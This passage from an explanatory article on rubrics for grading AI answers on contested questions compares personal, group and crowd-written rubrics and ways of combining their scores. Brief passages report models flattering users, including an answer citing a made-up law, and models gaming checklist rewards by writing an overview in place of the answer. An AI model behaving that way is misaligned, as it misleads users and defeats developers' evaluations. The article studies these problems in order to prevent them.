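The scores also measure only whether a rubric is well made. Somebody can write clear, distinct levels for "gets straight to the point" and then choose the gentler answer every time. Bai and colleagues didn't test whether the finished rubrics predicted the choices of the people who wrote them. A developer can test this by asking each writer to rank a few new answers and comparing that ranking with the rubric's.

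A smaller trial came closer to this. Six people each wrote a rubric, used it to grade a text, and then revised it, 1.9 times on average. One noticed that his criterion for organization also covered grammar, and narrowed it. Another found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the essay at the same time.

The daughter is unlikely to write a rubric on the day she learns that her father is dying. User-written rubrics are better suited to people who often repeat the same task, such as teachers, or to a patients' group writing on behalf of families like hers.

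### Rubrics for invented people

Personas cost much less than people. Li and colleagues had language models invent 100 of them, with ages, personality traits and levels of expertise. For each persona and problem, a model chose which of 20 to 25 attributes mattered (such as empathy or technical vocabulary), what the persona wanted on each, and how much each should count. Models also wrote the grading criteria. An answer's score is:

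$$\text{PrefAlign}(r) = \sum_j w_j\, g_j(r, v_j)$$

Here $v_j$ is what the persona wants on attribute *j*, $g_j$ is a grade of up to 5 for how well answer *r* provides it, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. Suppose one persona gives empathy a weight of 0.7 and plain language 0.3. An answer graded 5 for empathy and 2 for plain language scores 4.1 for this persona and 2.9 for a persona with the opposite weights.

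Li and colleagues tested 21 models, most of them now outdated, on problems from ten existing benchmarks. Each model answered first without knowing anything about the persona, then after a chance to ask the persona questions, and then with the persona's preferences written out in full. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29.0%), asking questions led to answers that suited the persona worse than those given with no information. The models could use up to five turns but asked about one and a half questions on average. Those that asked more tended to do better, so a single question may not be enough to learn what a person prefers.

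The study involved no real users. Three annotators checked a sample of the decisions about which attributes mattered, and agreed with each other only moderately (kappa = 0.463). The preferences also concern how to explain an answer, not what to recommend. A persona rubric like this could reward explaining palliative care in plain words, but the study gives no evidence that such a rubric could be used to decide whom to tell first.

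*PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) had a simulated reader write three to five criteria based on a real person's past choices, then revised stories to meet them. With one set of stories, a model judge preferred the version with written criteria to an otherwise identical version without them 69% of the time. With another set, both versions averaged 7.49 out of 10, so writing out the simulated reader's taste as a rubric didn't reliably help.

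### Rubrics learned from what a person has written or rated

A person's history is better evidence of their preferences than an invented profile. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read samples of someone's writing and propose criteria that describe it. The method keeps only the criteria that hold across those samples. Training then rewards the model for criteria that the person's own writing meets more fully than AI imitations do.

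The table shows how often each kind of text passed every criterion in a person's rubric.

| Task | The person's own text | Best AI imitation | AI text without personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

The rubrics easily reject generic text, but good imitations pass almost as often as genuine text. The method produced a usable rubric for at least 99% of people, compared with 49% to 75% for the same small model without training.

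An earlier version failed because Qiu and colleagues rewarded it only for finding criteria that the person's text satisfied. On the Amazon reviews, it produced criteria that every kind of text passed at least 99.8% of the time. If one person always meets a criterion, everyone else may too, so a personal rubric also has to be tested on other people's text.

These rubrics capture a person's writing style, which is a poor guide to the advice that person would want on a contested question. The daughter's old reviews show how she writes, but they don't show whom she would want a doctor to tell. The consistency check also filters one person's past for consensus, and it can discard a preference that matters only rarely.

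Ratings are closer to what a rubric needs. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that play fictional characters. Five volunteers chatted with them and rated about 1,000 replies each. For each volunteer, a model compared highly rated replies with poorly rated ones and wrote a personal rubric. The researchers then tested each rubric on conversations the model hadn't seen. They took pairs of replies that the volunteer had rated differently and checked whether the rubric ranked the higher-rated reply first, which guessing would do half the time.

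| Volunteer | Personal rubric | Generic rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.712 | 0.479 |
| 4 | 0.743 | 0.621 |
| 5 | 0.526 | 0.427 |
| Average | 0.613 | 0.507 |

This is the check that Bai and colleagues' study lacks, and the results are mixed. The personal rubrics did clearly better on average, but nearly all of their success came from volunteers 3 and 4. For the other three, they were only slightly better than guessing, and the generic rubric worked slightly better for volunteer 2. If 1,000 ratings give such uneven results, a few clicks won't be enough. The judge also did better when it could see the volunteer's next message, which is unavailable when grading a single reply.

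Zhu and colleagues then compared 16 AI systems using the personal rubrics, the generic rubric for single replies, and another shared rubric for whole conversations, which covered things like whether the character stayed consistent. No system came first for all five volunteers. Qwen3-Max ranked first for volunteer 1 but thirteenth for volunteer 4. GPT-5.4 led on the generic rubric and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the one for whole conversations. Here, simulated versions of the volunteers chatted with the systems and GPT-5.5 did the grading, so nobody knows whether the real volunteers would agree with the rankings.

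### Whether models know what a community wants

A developer who writes a separate rubric for each community could have a model predict what each one prefers, but the predictions may often be wrong. Lin and Wei tested 17 models using votes from 6,919 communities on the discussion site Reddit. Given a description of a community, a post and about four replies, each model had to pick the reply that the community liked best. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

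The models were even worse at predicting how a community's votes would divide. The best rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the replies was 0.17, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o mostly relied on the topic when asked to recognize a community from its votes. It was one of some models that appeared to do this task well, and was right 84.3% of the time, but it kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the votes.

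These models are all old, and current ones would probably do better. Upvotes are also a rough measure of values, since people upvote jokes. The benchmark tests descriptions of communities, not rubrics, but a model that can't predict what a community prefers has little basis for writing that community's rubric.

### When the label doesn't fit the person

Lin and Wei assume that members of a community largely share its values, but their data show plenty of disagreement. Votes on the average post were spread about as widely as if they had been split evenly among three replies. They also found that the most useful identity for predicting people's survey answers depended on the subject. Religion was most useful for questions about citizenship, and social status for questions about the role of government. A profile combining several identities did best.

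Suppose that 70% of families in the daughter's country tell relatives first. A system that picks the rubric by country will pick the wrong one for the other 30%, who would ask the patient first. Separate rubrics would then override that minority's preference, just as a single rubric would.

The best reply is to treat a label as a default that the user can change. If the daughter says that her father has always insisted on knowing everything, the system should give her statement more weight than her country. The system should also record how often it picks each rubric. A published family-first rubric does little to protect anyone if the system rarely uses it, and people who read only the criteria couldn't tell how often that happens.

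Invented personas need a similar check against real people. They are useful for finding situations that a panel hasn't considered, but before using a persona's rubric in training, the developer should ask a few people who fit the description to rank some sample answers. If their rankings differ from the rubric's, the developer should change the rubric.

Small groups pose a harder problem. The models in Lin and Wei's study were less accurate for small communities than for popular ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, fill such gaps by borrowing from similar users. Their system infers several possible rubrics for a user, scores an answer with each, and adds the average score that the answer gets from the rubrics of similar users:

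$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x=1}^{m} s_x^{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n} s_w^{\text{similar}}$$

This improved results by about 3% on tests of personalized scoring. But the two averages count equally, so the neighbours together have as much influence as the user. That is reasonable for a newcomer with a short history, but it pulls anyone with unusual views back towards the group. For a disputed criterion, asking people for their views works better than inferring them. Johnson and colleagues did this in workshops with only a few people from each community.

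### Comparing scores from different rubrics

A score of 0.9 under one person's rubric doesn't mean the same as 0.9 under another's, because one rubric may be easier to satisfy. In Zhu and colleagues' study, all 16 systems scored lower for volunteer 4 than for volunteer 1. The systems may have served volunteer 4 badly, or that volunteer's rubric may just have been stricter.

Rankings within one rubric avoid the problem, because a developer can report that X beats Y for one group but loses to Y for the other without claiming that either group is better served. The shared criteria allow comparisons across groups, as Zhu and colleagues' two shared rubrics do.

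Li and colleagues rescale their scores instead. On their scale, 0 means no better than a generic answer, 100 means as good as the answer the model gives when it knows the persona's preferences, and a negative score means worse than generic. This corrects for easy rubrics, but the formula divides by the gap between the generic and fully informed answers' scores. The rescaled scores become unstable when that gap is small, so the raw scores should appear beside them.

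### A shared core for facts and safety

Personal rubrics can also teach a model to tell people what they want to hear. Suppose an answer meets C1 to C3, recommends telling the family first, and cites a law that doesn't exist as support. It scores 1.00 under the family-first rubric because no criterion requires the law to be real.

The remedy is to put factual accuracy and safety in the core as vetoes, so that an answer failing either one fails overall. Li and colleagues similarly require an answer to be both correct and suited to the persona. Their results show why accuracy needs its own score. Models answered 65.2% of problems correctly with no information about the persona, 61.8% when they knew its preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask about them. The losses were largest in mathematics, though accuracy rose on some questions about everyday life. Li and colleagues didn't test whether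 models flatter users, so it is unclear how well a core prevents flattery.

Shared criteria can also prevent other tricks. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on checklists written for each prompt sometimes produced an overview of an answer instead of the answer. Adding universal criteria to the checklists was meant to stop this.

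Whoever writes the core can use it to favour their own side of the disagreement. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that if one research community defines when a model has changed its answer for good reasons, the definition will favour that community's idea of a good reason. A model that defers to another tradition will then appear to have given in without good reason. The seven physicians could do something similar by adding "respects the patient's right to hear first" to the core as a safety requirement. The family-first rubric would still exist, but answer Y could never pass it.

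A sensible rule is to choose the core's factual criteria based on evidence, and to include a value judgment only if every group accepts it. A claim about what the law requires can then be mandatory for every group, even one that dislikes the law. The father's right to hear first stays out of the core unless both groups accept it.

### Unknown users and shared decisions

Separate rubrics support steerable pluralism because they can reward a model for adapting to the daughter's values once it knows them. They don't determine what the model should do before then, and the best default depends on how strongly each group objects to the other's advice. The table shows the average score of each answer if seven users in ten belong to the father-first group.

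| What each group's rubric does | Answer W | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards its own option | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Also subtracts a point for the other option | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

If the groups merely prefer their own option, the best default is Z, which presents both. If they object to each other's option, X gets the highest average, so the majority's advice becomes the default for everyone the system doesn't recognize. A developer who doesn't want that can add a core criterion that rewards asking what the father would want, since the answer could show which rubric applies.

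Asking the daughter still doesn't settle whose values should count. She may want the family to hear about her father's illness before he does, while he would be furious to learn that they had discussed it without him. A model that adapts to her serves the person who typed the question, and no rubric represents her father's values.

*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) describes a project in which researchers reduced more than 600 descriptions from residents' comments about public spaces to four criteria. Different groups then rated the same spaces differently. The study recommends reporting each group's ratings separately, and argues that combining the criteria into one index involves trade-offs that need public justification. Separate ratings can show planners which group would be unhappy with a design, but a city can't build a different version of the same square for each group.

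## Keeping conflicting criteria in one rubric

A developer can't always give each group its own rubric. The daughter may say nothing about her family, and some answers, such as a hospital leaflet, go to everybody at once. The remaining option is to keep C4 (asking the father first) and C5 (telling the family first) in one rubric. The author then has to decide how to score an answer against two conflicting criteria.

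### OpenAI's crowd-written rubrics

OpenAI tried this with about 1,000 people from 19 countries. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is the resulting collection of rubrics for contested questions, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The researchers based the questions on OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. They used parts where the right behaviour could depend on a person's values. For each question, a language model wrote answers from several points of view, and the researchers picked four of the answers at random.

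Participants saw up to 20 questions each. For every question, they had three tasks:

1. Rank the four answers.
2. Rate six criteria that the researchers had prepared, from −10 to +10. A positive rating means "do this", a negative one means "avoid this", and the size shows how much the participant cares.
3. Write and rate further criteria, if they wish.

Nobody else saw the criteria that a participant added, so each of those has a single rating, from its author.

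Language models then removed criteria that ignored the instructions (such as "Yes"), were unclear, had little to do with the question, or were too subjective or self-contradictory to apply. About 15,000 criteria for 986 questions remained. One self-contradictory criterion was "be neutral and take a position on one side". The person who wrote it may have meant that the answer should set out both sides and then recommend one, which would be a sensible request.

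OpenAI released the remaining criteria in two versions. The full version keeps all of them, with their ratings, even where they conflict. It has an average of 15.4 criteria per question, from about 17 participants. Language models and human reviewers produced the core version from it in three steps:

1. Reword every criterion so that its weight is positive. For example, participants disliked answers hinting that poorer people are lazy, so the core version tells the model not to imply this.
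2. Merge criteria that repeat one another, and adjust their ratings.
3. Keep up to four criteria with the highest average ratings, as long as they are compatible and don't repeat the same idea.

About 95% of the questions have four core criteria, and the rest have two or three.

This procedure sometimes favours one side of a conflict and sometimes drops both. One question is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion limits the answer to economics unless the user asks for moral or religious commentary, while others call for Islamic context or a discussion of harm to women. The core version requires the answer to mention gender equality, which conflicts with the economics-only criterion. Another question comes from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women without being sued. The full version favours both a clear moral objection and a neutral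 tone that doesn't scold, and the core version includes neither. Someone who reads only the core criteria can't tell that there was a conflict or how it was handled.

### How a criterion can stay in the rubric and still lose

The core version's score is the share of its criteria that an answer meets. The full version uses the ratings:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i \bar r_i\, n_i^{1/4}\, I_i}{\text{highest achievable total}}$$

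Here $\bar r_i$ is a criterion's average rating, $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it, and $I_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The fourth root gives only slightly more weight to criteria that more people rated. At the same average rating, a criterion with 16 ratings counts twice as much as a criterion with one.

The formula averages positive and negative ratings, so a minority's criterion can become a penalty. Suppose the ten physicians rate every criterion they want at 10, and the two sides rate each other's criterion at −10. Physicians who merely don't want C2 or C3 rate it 0. C4 then averages +4 and C5 averages −4, so an answer that gives the minority's advice loses points for it.

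The result changes if C5 isn't among the prepared criteria and one of the three dissenters writes it in. Only that physician rates it, so it keeps its full 10 points.

| How C5 entered the rubric | Answer W | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared in advance, so all ten physicians rate it | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Written in by one physician, who alone rates it | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

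In the first row, Y scores lower than W, the response that avoids the question. In the second row, Y beats X, the majority's choice. The ten physicians hold the same opinions in both rows, and the only difference is whether somebody thought of C5 before the ratings began.

The two released versions therefore lose views at several points, and a reader can recover most of them.

| Stage | What drops out | Can a reader recover it? |
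|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Criteria that language models found unclear, contradictory, too subjective or irrelevant | No, the release doesn't include them |
| Full version, as a list | Nothing more | – |
| Full version, as a score | Opposing ratings, which cancel out in the average | Yes, from the individual ratings |
| Core version | All but two to four criteria, including at least one side of every conflict | Yes, by comparing it with the full version |

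The full list is the more useful of the two for serving people with differing values, because a researcher can use it to score answers separately for different groups, as Hitzig and colleagues recommend when opinion is split. But the data are limited for this purpose. Each question has about 17 raters from a pool that spans 19 countries, so many countries have no rater for a given question. Most of the criteria also have only one rating, so a researcher can't tell whether other people from the author's country would agree.

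### What the scores predicted

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new people from 31 countries. For each of 140 questions, people ranked the crowd's favourite answer from the first study, a rewrite of it that met up to three more of the full version's criteria, and a rewrite meant only to be clearer and more helpful.

Participants preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This held for both versions of the rubric, and for new and returning participants. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, with the full version ordering 75% of pairs correctly and the core version 76%. They predicted people's preferences fairly reliably when the gap between two scores was large, but only slightly better than chance when it was small.

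This test is weak evidence that four criteria are as good as fifteen, because it could hardly detect what the core version drops. All three answers were derived from the crowd's favourite, so they probably didn't differ much on the disputed points, and a rubric judged against the crowd's combined ranking gets no credit for serving a minority. In the original study, where the four answers took different points of view, the full version ordered 61% of pairs as the crowd did and the core version 58%. The researchers caution against comparing these figures with the later, higher ones, because the sets of answers were so different. But the original study used answers that disagreed about values, which is the situation a rubric with conflicting criteria is for.

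OpenAI also used the rubrics to compare five models from its GPT-5 family, which newer models have since replaced. All five scored well above 50% on both versions. The "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, scored higher than their chat counterparts. An internal model that complies more often with harmful requests scored lowest.

Scores on individual criteria are more informative than the totals. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay" without saying what the beliefs are. GPT-5-Thinking met all four core criteria. GPT-5-Chat met two, missing one about encouraging the parent to express unconditional love and another about providing conversation starters and a short script. If a critic considers the unconditional love criterion too culturally specific, GPT-5-Thinking still scores higher without it, with 3 out of 3 against 2 out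 of 3.

A third criterion requires the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Some religious parents would reject this criterion, but the core version doesn't show this. The judge also marked GPT-5-Chat's answer as meeting the criterion, although the answer leaves a blank for the family's own belief and never says that the two kinds of relationship are equally legitimate. The judge appears to have accepted a respectful tone in place of the affirmation.

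OpenAI had already changed parts of its Model Spec in response to the same participants' rankings. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) compared those rankings with those of a model that ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and the gaps were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In making its changes, OpenAI concentrated on preferences that the participants shared and left disagreement among them for later research, which amounts to consensus filtering. The full version of CoVal is more useful here because it publishes that disagreement.

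### Accepting any one of several criteria

An author can also treat rival criteria as alternatives and give full credit for meeting any one of them. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) does this when grading AI tutors' responses to students who refuse to work, get upset or stop paying attention. Language models turned 300 published case studies into 923 short dialogues and drew the criteria from what had worked for the real students. Each rubric has about three criteria for what the tutor should say next, and slightly fewer for a plan covering several weeks.

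The rule exists because the criteria describe different ways of helping the same student. A tutor who had to satisfy several at once would do best with a broad, abstract response, which might score higher than a single approach carried out well.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on only 55.8% of items, even though the rule sounds lenient. In one case, a student refuses to present her work because she thinks it is wrong. The documented approach was to check with her that the work was accurate. All 11 models instead reassured her that mistakes were acceptable, which did not address her belief that the work was wrong.

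A rule like this accepts only the alternatives on its list, so a good response fails if no case study recorded it. A longer list also makes success more likely. If a response has an independent 30% chance of meeting each criterion, it succeeds 51% of the time with two criteria and 66% of the time with three. The full version of CoVal has the opposite problem, because its longer lists are harder to satisfy. In both cases, average scores aren't comparable between questions with different numbers of criteria.

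For the daughter's question, the any-one-of rule should cover only C4 and C5. An answer must still suggest palliative care and avoid guessing how long her father will live, because those criteria aren't alternatives to anything.

### Criteria that depend on the circumstances

When missing context causes a conflict, an author can resolve it by attaching a condition to each criterion.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an early system built on this idea. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should answer one of three questions, including one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot asked what they pay attention to when they make such choices, and summarized each reply as a "value". GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants voted on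 whether the person in the story had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the system linked the two values and recorded the context in which the link holds. The resulting "moral graph" has 85 values and 100 links.

The researchers found that many conflicts disappeared once they recorded the context or someone proposed a value that balanced the two in conflict. They left the remaining conflicts, about 4%, out of the graph, so a model that follows it has no guidance on those. About 89% of participants considered the result fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest.

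The low number of conflicts is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, which may have biased the votes, as Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. A link also needs only a majority, so the graph has no link for participants who thought the supposedly wiser value was worse.

The physicians can use conditions without building a graph.

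| What the prompt says about the father | Contested criterion that counts |
|---|---|
| He wants to hear medical news himself | C4: father first |
| He has asked his family to handle medical matters | C5: family first |
| Nothing | A new criterion: "suggests finding out what he would want" |

The judge ignores any criterion whose condition doesn't hold, so that criterion doesn't count toward the points earned or the points available. If the three dissenters would tell the family first even when nobody knows what he wants, the last row is still in dispute.

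The conditions should depend on facts about the father, not on the daughter's opinion. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks a crowd's answers into separate claims and measures how many of them a model's answer covers. It found that models covered fewer of the claims once a user had revealed a belief. If C5 applied whenever the daughter said she would rather tell the family, the rubric would reward that behavior.

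### Three ways to combine the groups' scores

Suppose the developer has a rubric for each group, as in the case of separate rubrics, but needs one score per answer. The simplest choice is an average weighted by the size of the groups. Another is the lowest score that any group gives:

$$s_{\text{average}} = \sum_g p_g s_g \qquad\qquad s_{\text{lowest}} = \min_g s_g$$

Here $s_g$ is the score from group *g*'s rubric and $p_g$ is that group's share of the panel, 0.7 or 0.3. The any-one-of rule does not use group scores. It gives one point for each of C1 to C3 and a fourth point for meeting either C4 or C5.

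| Score | Answer W | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father-first group's rubric | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Family-first group's rubric | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average weighted by group size | 0.75 | 0.925 | 0.825 | 1.00 |
| Lowest group score | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Any one of C4 and C5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Answer Z, which presents both courses, gets full marks under every rule, so the rules differ only in how they score the other three. Averaging scores the majority's advice above the minority's, and both above evasion. The lowest-score rule scores taking a side no higher than avoiding the question. The any-one-of rule gives full marks to any answer that addresses the question, so it doesn't reward the model for choosing Z over X or Y.

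These differences carry over into training. If all four answers are in the group, the lowest-score rule gives Z an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so it discourages both one-sided answers as strongly as the evasive one. The any-one-of rule gives W an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58 each.

The lowest-score rule protects a small group as much as a large one, but it also gives a group more influence if its rubric is harder to satisfy. Suppose the family-first group adds a fifth criterion that none of the four answers meets. Its scores fall to 0.60 for W and X and 0.80 for Y and Z. The lowest scores for W, X, Y and Z are now 0.60, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.80, so Y moves above X even though the answers and the father-first group's rubric haven't changed. Before using the rule, the author should check that the groups' rubrics are about equally easy to satisfy.

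### When no answer can satisfy both sides

Sometimes Z isn't available. The daughter may ask for one recommendation and nothing else, or a hospital may have an AI system send a single first message to either the father or his relatives. Only W, X and Y are then left, and the table shows the advantage *A* that each would get under group relative policy optimization.

| Rule | Answer W | Answer X | Answer Y | What training encourages |
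|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by group size | −1.16 | +1.28 | −0.12 | The majority's advice |
| Lowest group score | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Any one of C4 and C5 | −1.41 | +0.71 | +0.71 | Taking either side |

With averaging, training still moves the model away from the minority's advice, even though the rubric includes it. The lowest-score rule produces a three-way tie, so the model keeps its existing behavior, including any tendency to avoid the question.

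Of the three rules, only the any-one-of rule rewards a direct answer without dictating which side it takes. But it only permits the minority's advice and does not promote it. As with consensus filtering, the score does not correct a model that already favours one course, so the developer still has to count how often the model recommends each.

Which rule to use should depend on who receives the answer. Averaging the scores makes sense if each user gets a separate answer and the aim is to suit as many of them as possible. Taking the lowest score makes sense for a leaflet that both groups will read, provided an answer like Z exists. The any-one-of rule is best when either course would be acceptable and a vague answer would be worse than both.

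### Reporting a spread of scores

In a test, the developer doesn't have to combine the groups' scores. They can report X's score as 1.00 for one group and 0.75 for the other, much as a permitted range of weights gives a range of results. Readers can then combine the scores by whichever rule they prefer.

Keeping the groups' scores separate also avoids a problem with the lowest-score rule. Suppose model P always gives answer X, while model Q gives X to half its users and Y to the other half.

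| Measure | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Father-first group's average | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Family-first group's average | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Average weighted by group size | 0.925 | 0.875 |
| Lowest score, taken for each answer and then averaged | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest of the two groups' averages | 0.75 | 0.875 |

P scores higher on the weighted average. The two models tie if the developer takes the lowest group score for each answer, but Q scores higher if the developer averages each group's scores first and then takes the lower average. Q looks fair to both groups over the whole test even if it chooses between X and Y at random, which gives half of each group the other group's advice. Developers who report a lowest score should therefore say whether they took it before or after averaging.

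A spread is most informative where people disagree. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports how ambiguous each item is and how stable the ranking is, as well as the scores. On the ConvAbuse dataset, where raters were unanimous on 78.4% of responses, three ways of combining their labels ranked the systems identically. This is weak evidence because there were only two systems, but it fits the idea that the method of combining labels matters little when nearly everyone agrees. A rubric author can save effort by reporting spreads only for contested criteria.

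### Whether such rubrics reward hedging

A fair objection is that a rubric with conflicting criteria trains a model to list every view without committing to one. The daughter asked for help, and "some families do this, others do that" gives her very little.

Hitzig and colleagues also warn that models trained on their scores could learn to write long, checklist-style answers that satisfy criteria superficially, and note that a full score on the longer rubrics would require an overly long answer. An ordinary weighted sum makes this worse because, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* warns, easy points can offset a serious failure. Suppose an answer names both courses in half a sentence, meets C1 and C2, and then guesses that the father has three months to live. If each of the five criteria is worth one point, it scores 0.80, the same as X. The point for briefly mentioning the family has offset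 an error that eight of the ten physicians wanted to prevent.

Rewording the criteria solves much of the problem. C4 and C5 could require the answer to explain why a family might choose each course and when that course would be a bad idea, with no credit for just mentioning it. The rubric's author can also add a criterion for helping the daughter decide, for example by asking what her father has said about other illnesses. Participants in Klingefjord and colleagues' study similarly considered it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints.

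Rewording the criteria can't help if each group subtracts a point for the other's advice. Under the lowest-score rule, the evasive W then ties with Z for first place. Adding "addresses whom to approach first" to both rubrics changes the lowest scores to 0.60 for W, X and Y and 0.80 for Z, which separates the useful balanced answer from the evasive one. If Z isn't available, the evasive answer still ties with answers that take a side, and the rubric's author should use a different rule.

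Presenting both sides is also the right answer to some questions. Participants in CoVal asked for it on universal basic income, where the core version calls for thorough pros and cons. But presenting both sides is a poor answer to someone with stroke symptoms, and a panel should not write conflicting criteria for that case just because one member dissents.

### When one of the views is a mistake

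The other serious objection is that these rubrics can treat an error as a point of view. Suppose again that three of the ten physicians wrongly believe a safe drug is dangerous. The any-one-of rule gives full marks to an answer that warns against the drug, and the lowest-score rule lets those three lower the score of every answer that recommends it. These two rules best protect a minority's values, but they also protect its mistakes more than the weighted average does, which limits the three physicians' influence to 30%.

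As with group-aware consensus, the remedy is to check factual claims first. *TutorCaseBench* admits an alternative only if a published case study reports that it worked, so critics can examine the source for each one. Its rubrics also list strategies that failed, as examples of what shouldn't earn credit. One successful case is modest evidence, though, and 12 university students, not experienced teachers, checked the rubrics against the papers.

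CoVal's cleaning process screened for unclear and irrelevant criteria, not false ones. Hitzig and colleagues warn that training on the scores without safeguards could amplify biased or harmful criteria, and present the collection mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research. A developer who wants to train on it should first review the criteria for factual errors and safety problems.

A single criterion often mixes facts and values. One physician may support C5 because she believes that patients die sooner if they hear bad news directly, a claim that evidence could refute. Another may support it because many fathers expect their families to speak for them, and a study of survival times wouldn't change his mind. The author should ask each supporter for a reason before deciding whether C5 is an error. If the claim about survival is false, the first physician may withdraw her support, but C5 should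 stay in the rubric as long as the second physician's reason holds.

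## Checking a finished rubric for views it has lost

Suppose the physicians have finished their rubric, which contains C1 to C4. An author who kept the votes can measure how far the rubric departs from each person's views, and an outside reviewer can learn a lot from the rubric alone.

### Scoring the same answers with each person's own rubric

The most direct check compares the final rubric with the rubrics its authors would have used on their own:

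1. Collect sample answers that differ on the contested point. Include one answer for each side, one that presents both views and one that presents neither.
2. Have each panel member score the answers with the criteria and weights that they personally wanted.
3. Score the same answers with the final rubric.
4. For each pair of answers that a panel member ranked one above the other, record whether the final rubric keeps that order, makes the two tie or reverses them. Report the counts by group.

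Panel members should mark the answers themselves, because in MultiPref a rater's overall choice conflicted with other people's marks far more often than with the rater's own. A shared rubric doesn't remove such differences. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), experts used a single rubric with a written description of every score but still applied different assumptions and thresholds.

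For the daughter's question, each physician's own rubric gives one point for every criterion they voted for. All four answers meet C1 to C3, so only C4 (asking the father first) and C5 (telling the family first) affect how the answers rank. The table shows which answer in each pair scores higher.

| Pair | Own rubrics of the seven | Own rubrics of the three | Final rubric (C1 to C4) |
|---|---|---|---|
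| W (neither) and X (father first) | X | tie | X |
| W and Y (family first) | tie | Y | tie |
| W and Z (both) | Z | Z | Z |
| X and Y | X | Y | X |
| X and Z | tie | Z | tie |
| Y and Z | Z | tie | Z |

Each group has four strict preferences. The final rubric reproduces all four for the seven physicians. For the other three, it reproduces only the preference for Z over W, which the seven share. It reverses their preference for Y over X and turns the remaining two into ties. Average agreement across all ten physicians is (7 × 100% + 3 × 25%) / 10 = 77.5%, which looks decent but hides how badly the rubric fits the three.

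The same check works for the other ways of handling the dispute. In the table below, "kept", "tied" and "reversed" refer to each group's four preferences.

| Final rubric | The seven | The three | Average kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 to C3 (80% threshold) | 4 tied | 4 tied | 0% |
| C1 to C4 (majority inclusion) | 4 kept | 1 kept, 2 tied, 1 reversed | 77.5% |
| C1 to C5, averaged weights | 4 kept | 3 kept, 1 reversed | 92.5% |
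| C1 to C5, equal weights | 3 kept, 1 tied | 3 kept, 1 tied | 75% |
| C1 to C3, plus either C4 or C5 | 2 kept, 2 tied | 2 kept, 2 tied | 50% |

An author who looked only at the average would choose majority inclusion over equal weights, even though equal weights keep three out of four preferences for both groups and reverse none. Reversals need a separate count because they do more damage in training than ties. A tie between X and Y doesn't push the model to change how often it recommends each, but a reversal rewards it for moving away from what the group wanted. The 80% threshold neither reproduces nor reverses any preferences for either group.

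The choice of sample answers limits what this check can find. If the author compares only W and Z, the majority rubric agrees with all ten physicians, so the check misses the problem. It would usually also miss the problem if the answers were drawn at random from a model that nearly always advises asking the father first, because they would rarely include Y.

Votes also can't reveal a criterion that nobody proposed. To look for missing criteria, the author can ask a few people who haven't seen the rubric to write their own criteria for the same question, then compare them with the rubric, much as Liu and colleagues compared their rubrics with software maintainers' criteria. The author should read each criterion the rubric doesn't cover, since a rubric with good overall coverage can still miss the same person's point every time.

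### Testing a rubric without the votes

An outside reviewer usually has the rubric but no record of what each contributor wanted. The reviewer can still take an answer, change only the view it presents, and see whether the score changes.

| Edit | Answer becomes | Score under C1 to C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Add "ask the father first" to W | X | rises from 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Add "tell the family first" to W | Y | stays at 0.75 |
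| Remove "ask the father first" from Z | Y | falls from 1.00 to 0.75 |
| Remove "tell the family first" from Z | X | stays at 1.00 |

The score reflects only one of the two views, so the reviewer can tell that the rubric favors that view without knowing that a vote took place.

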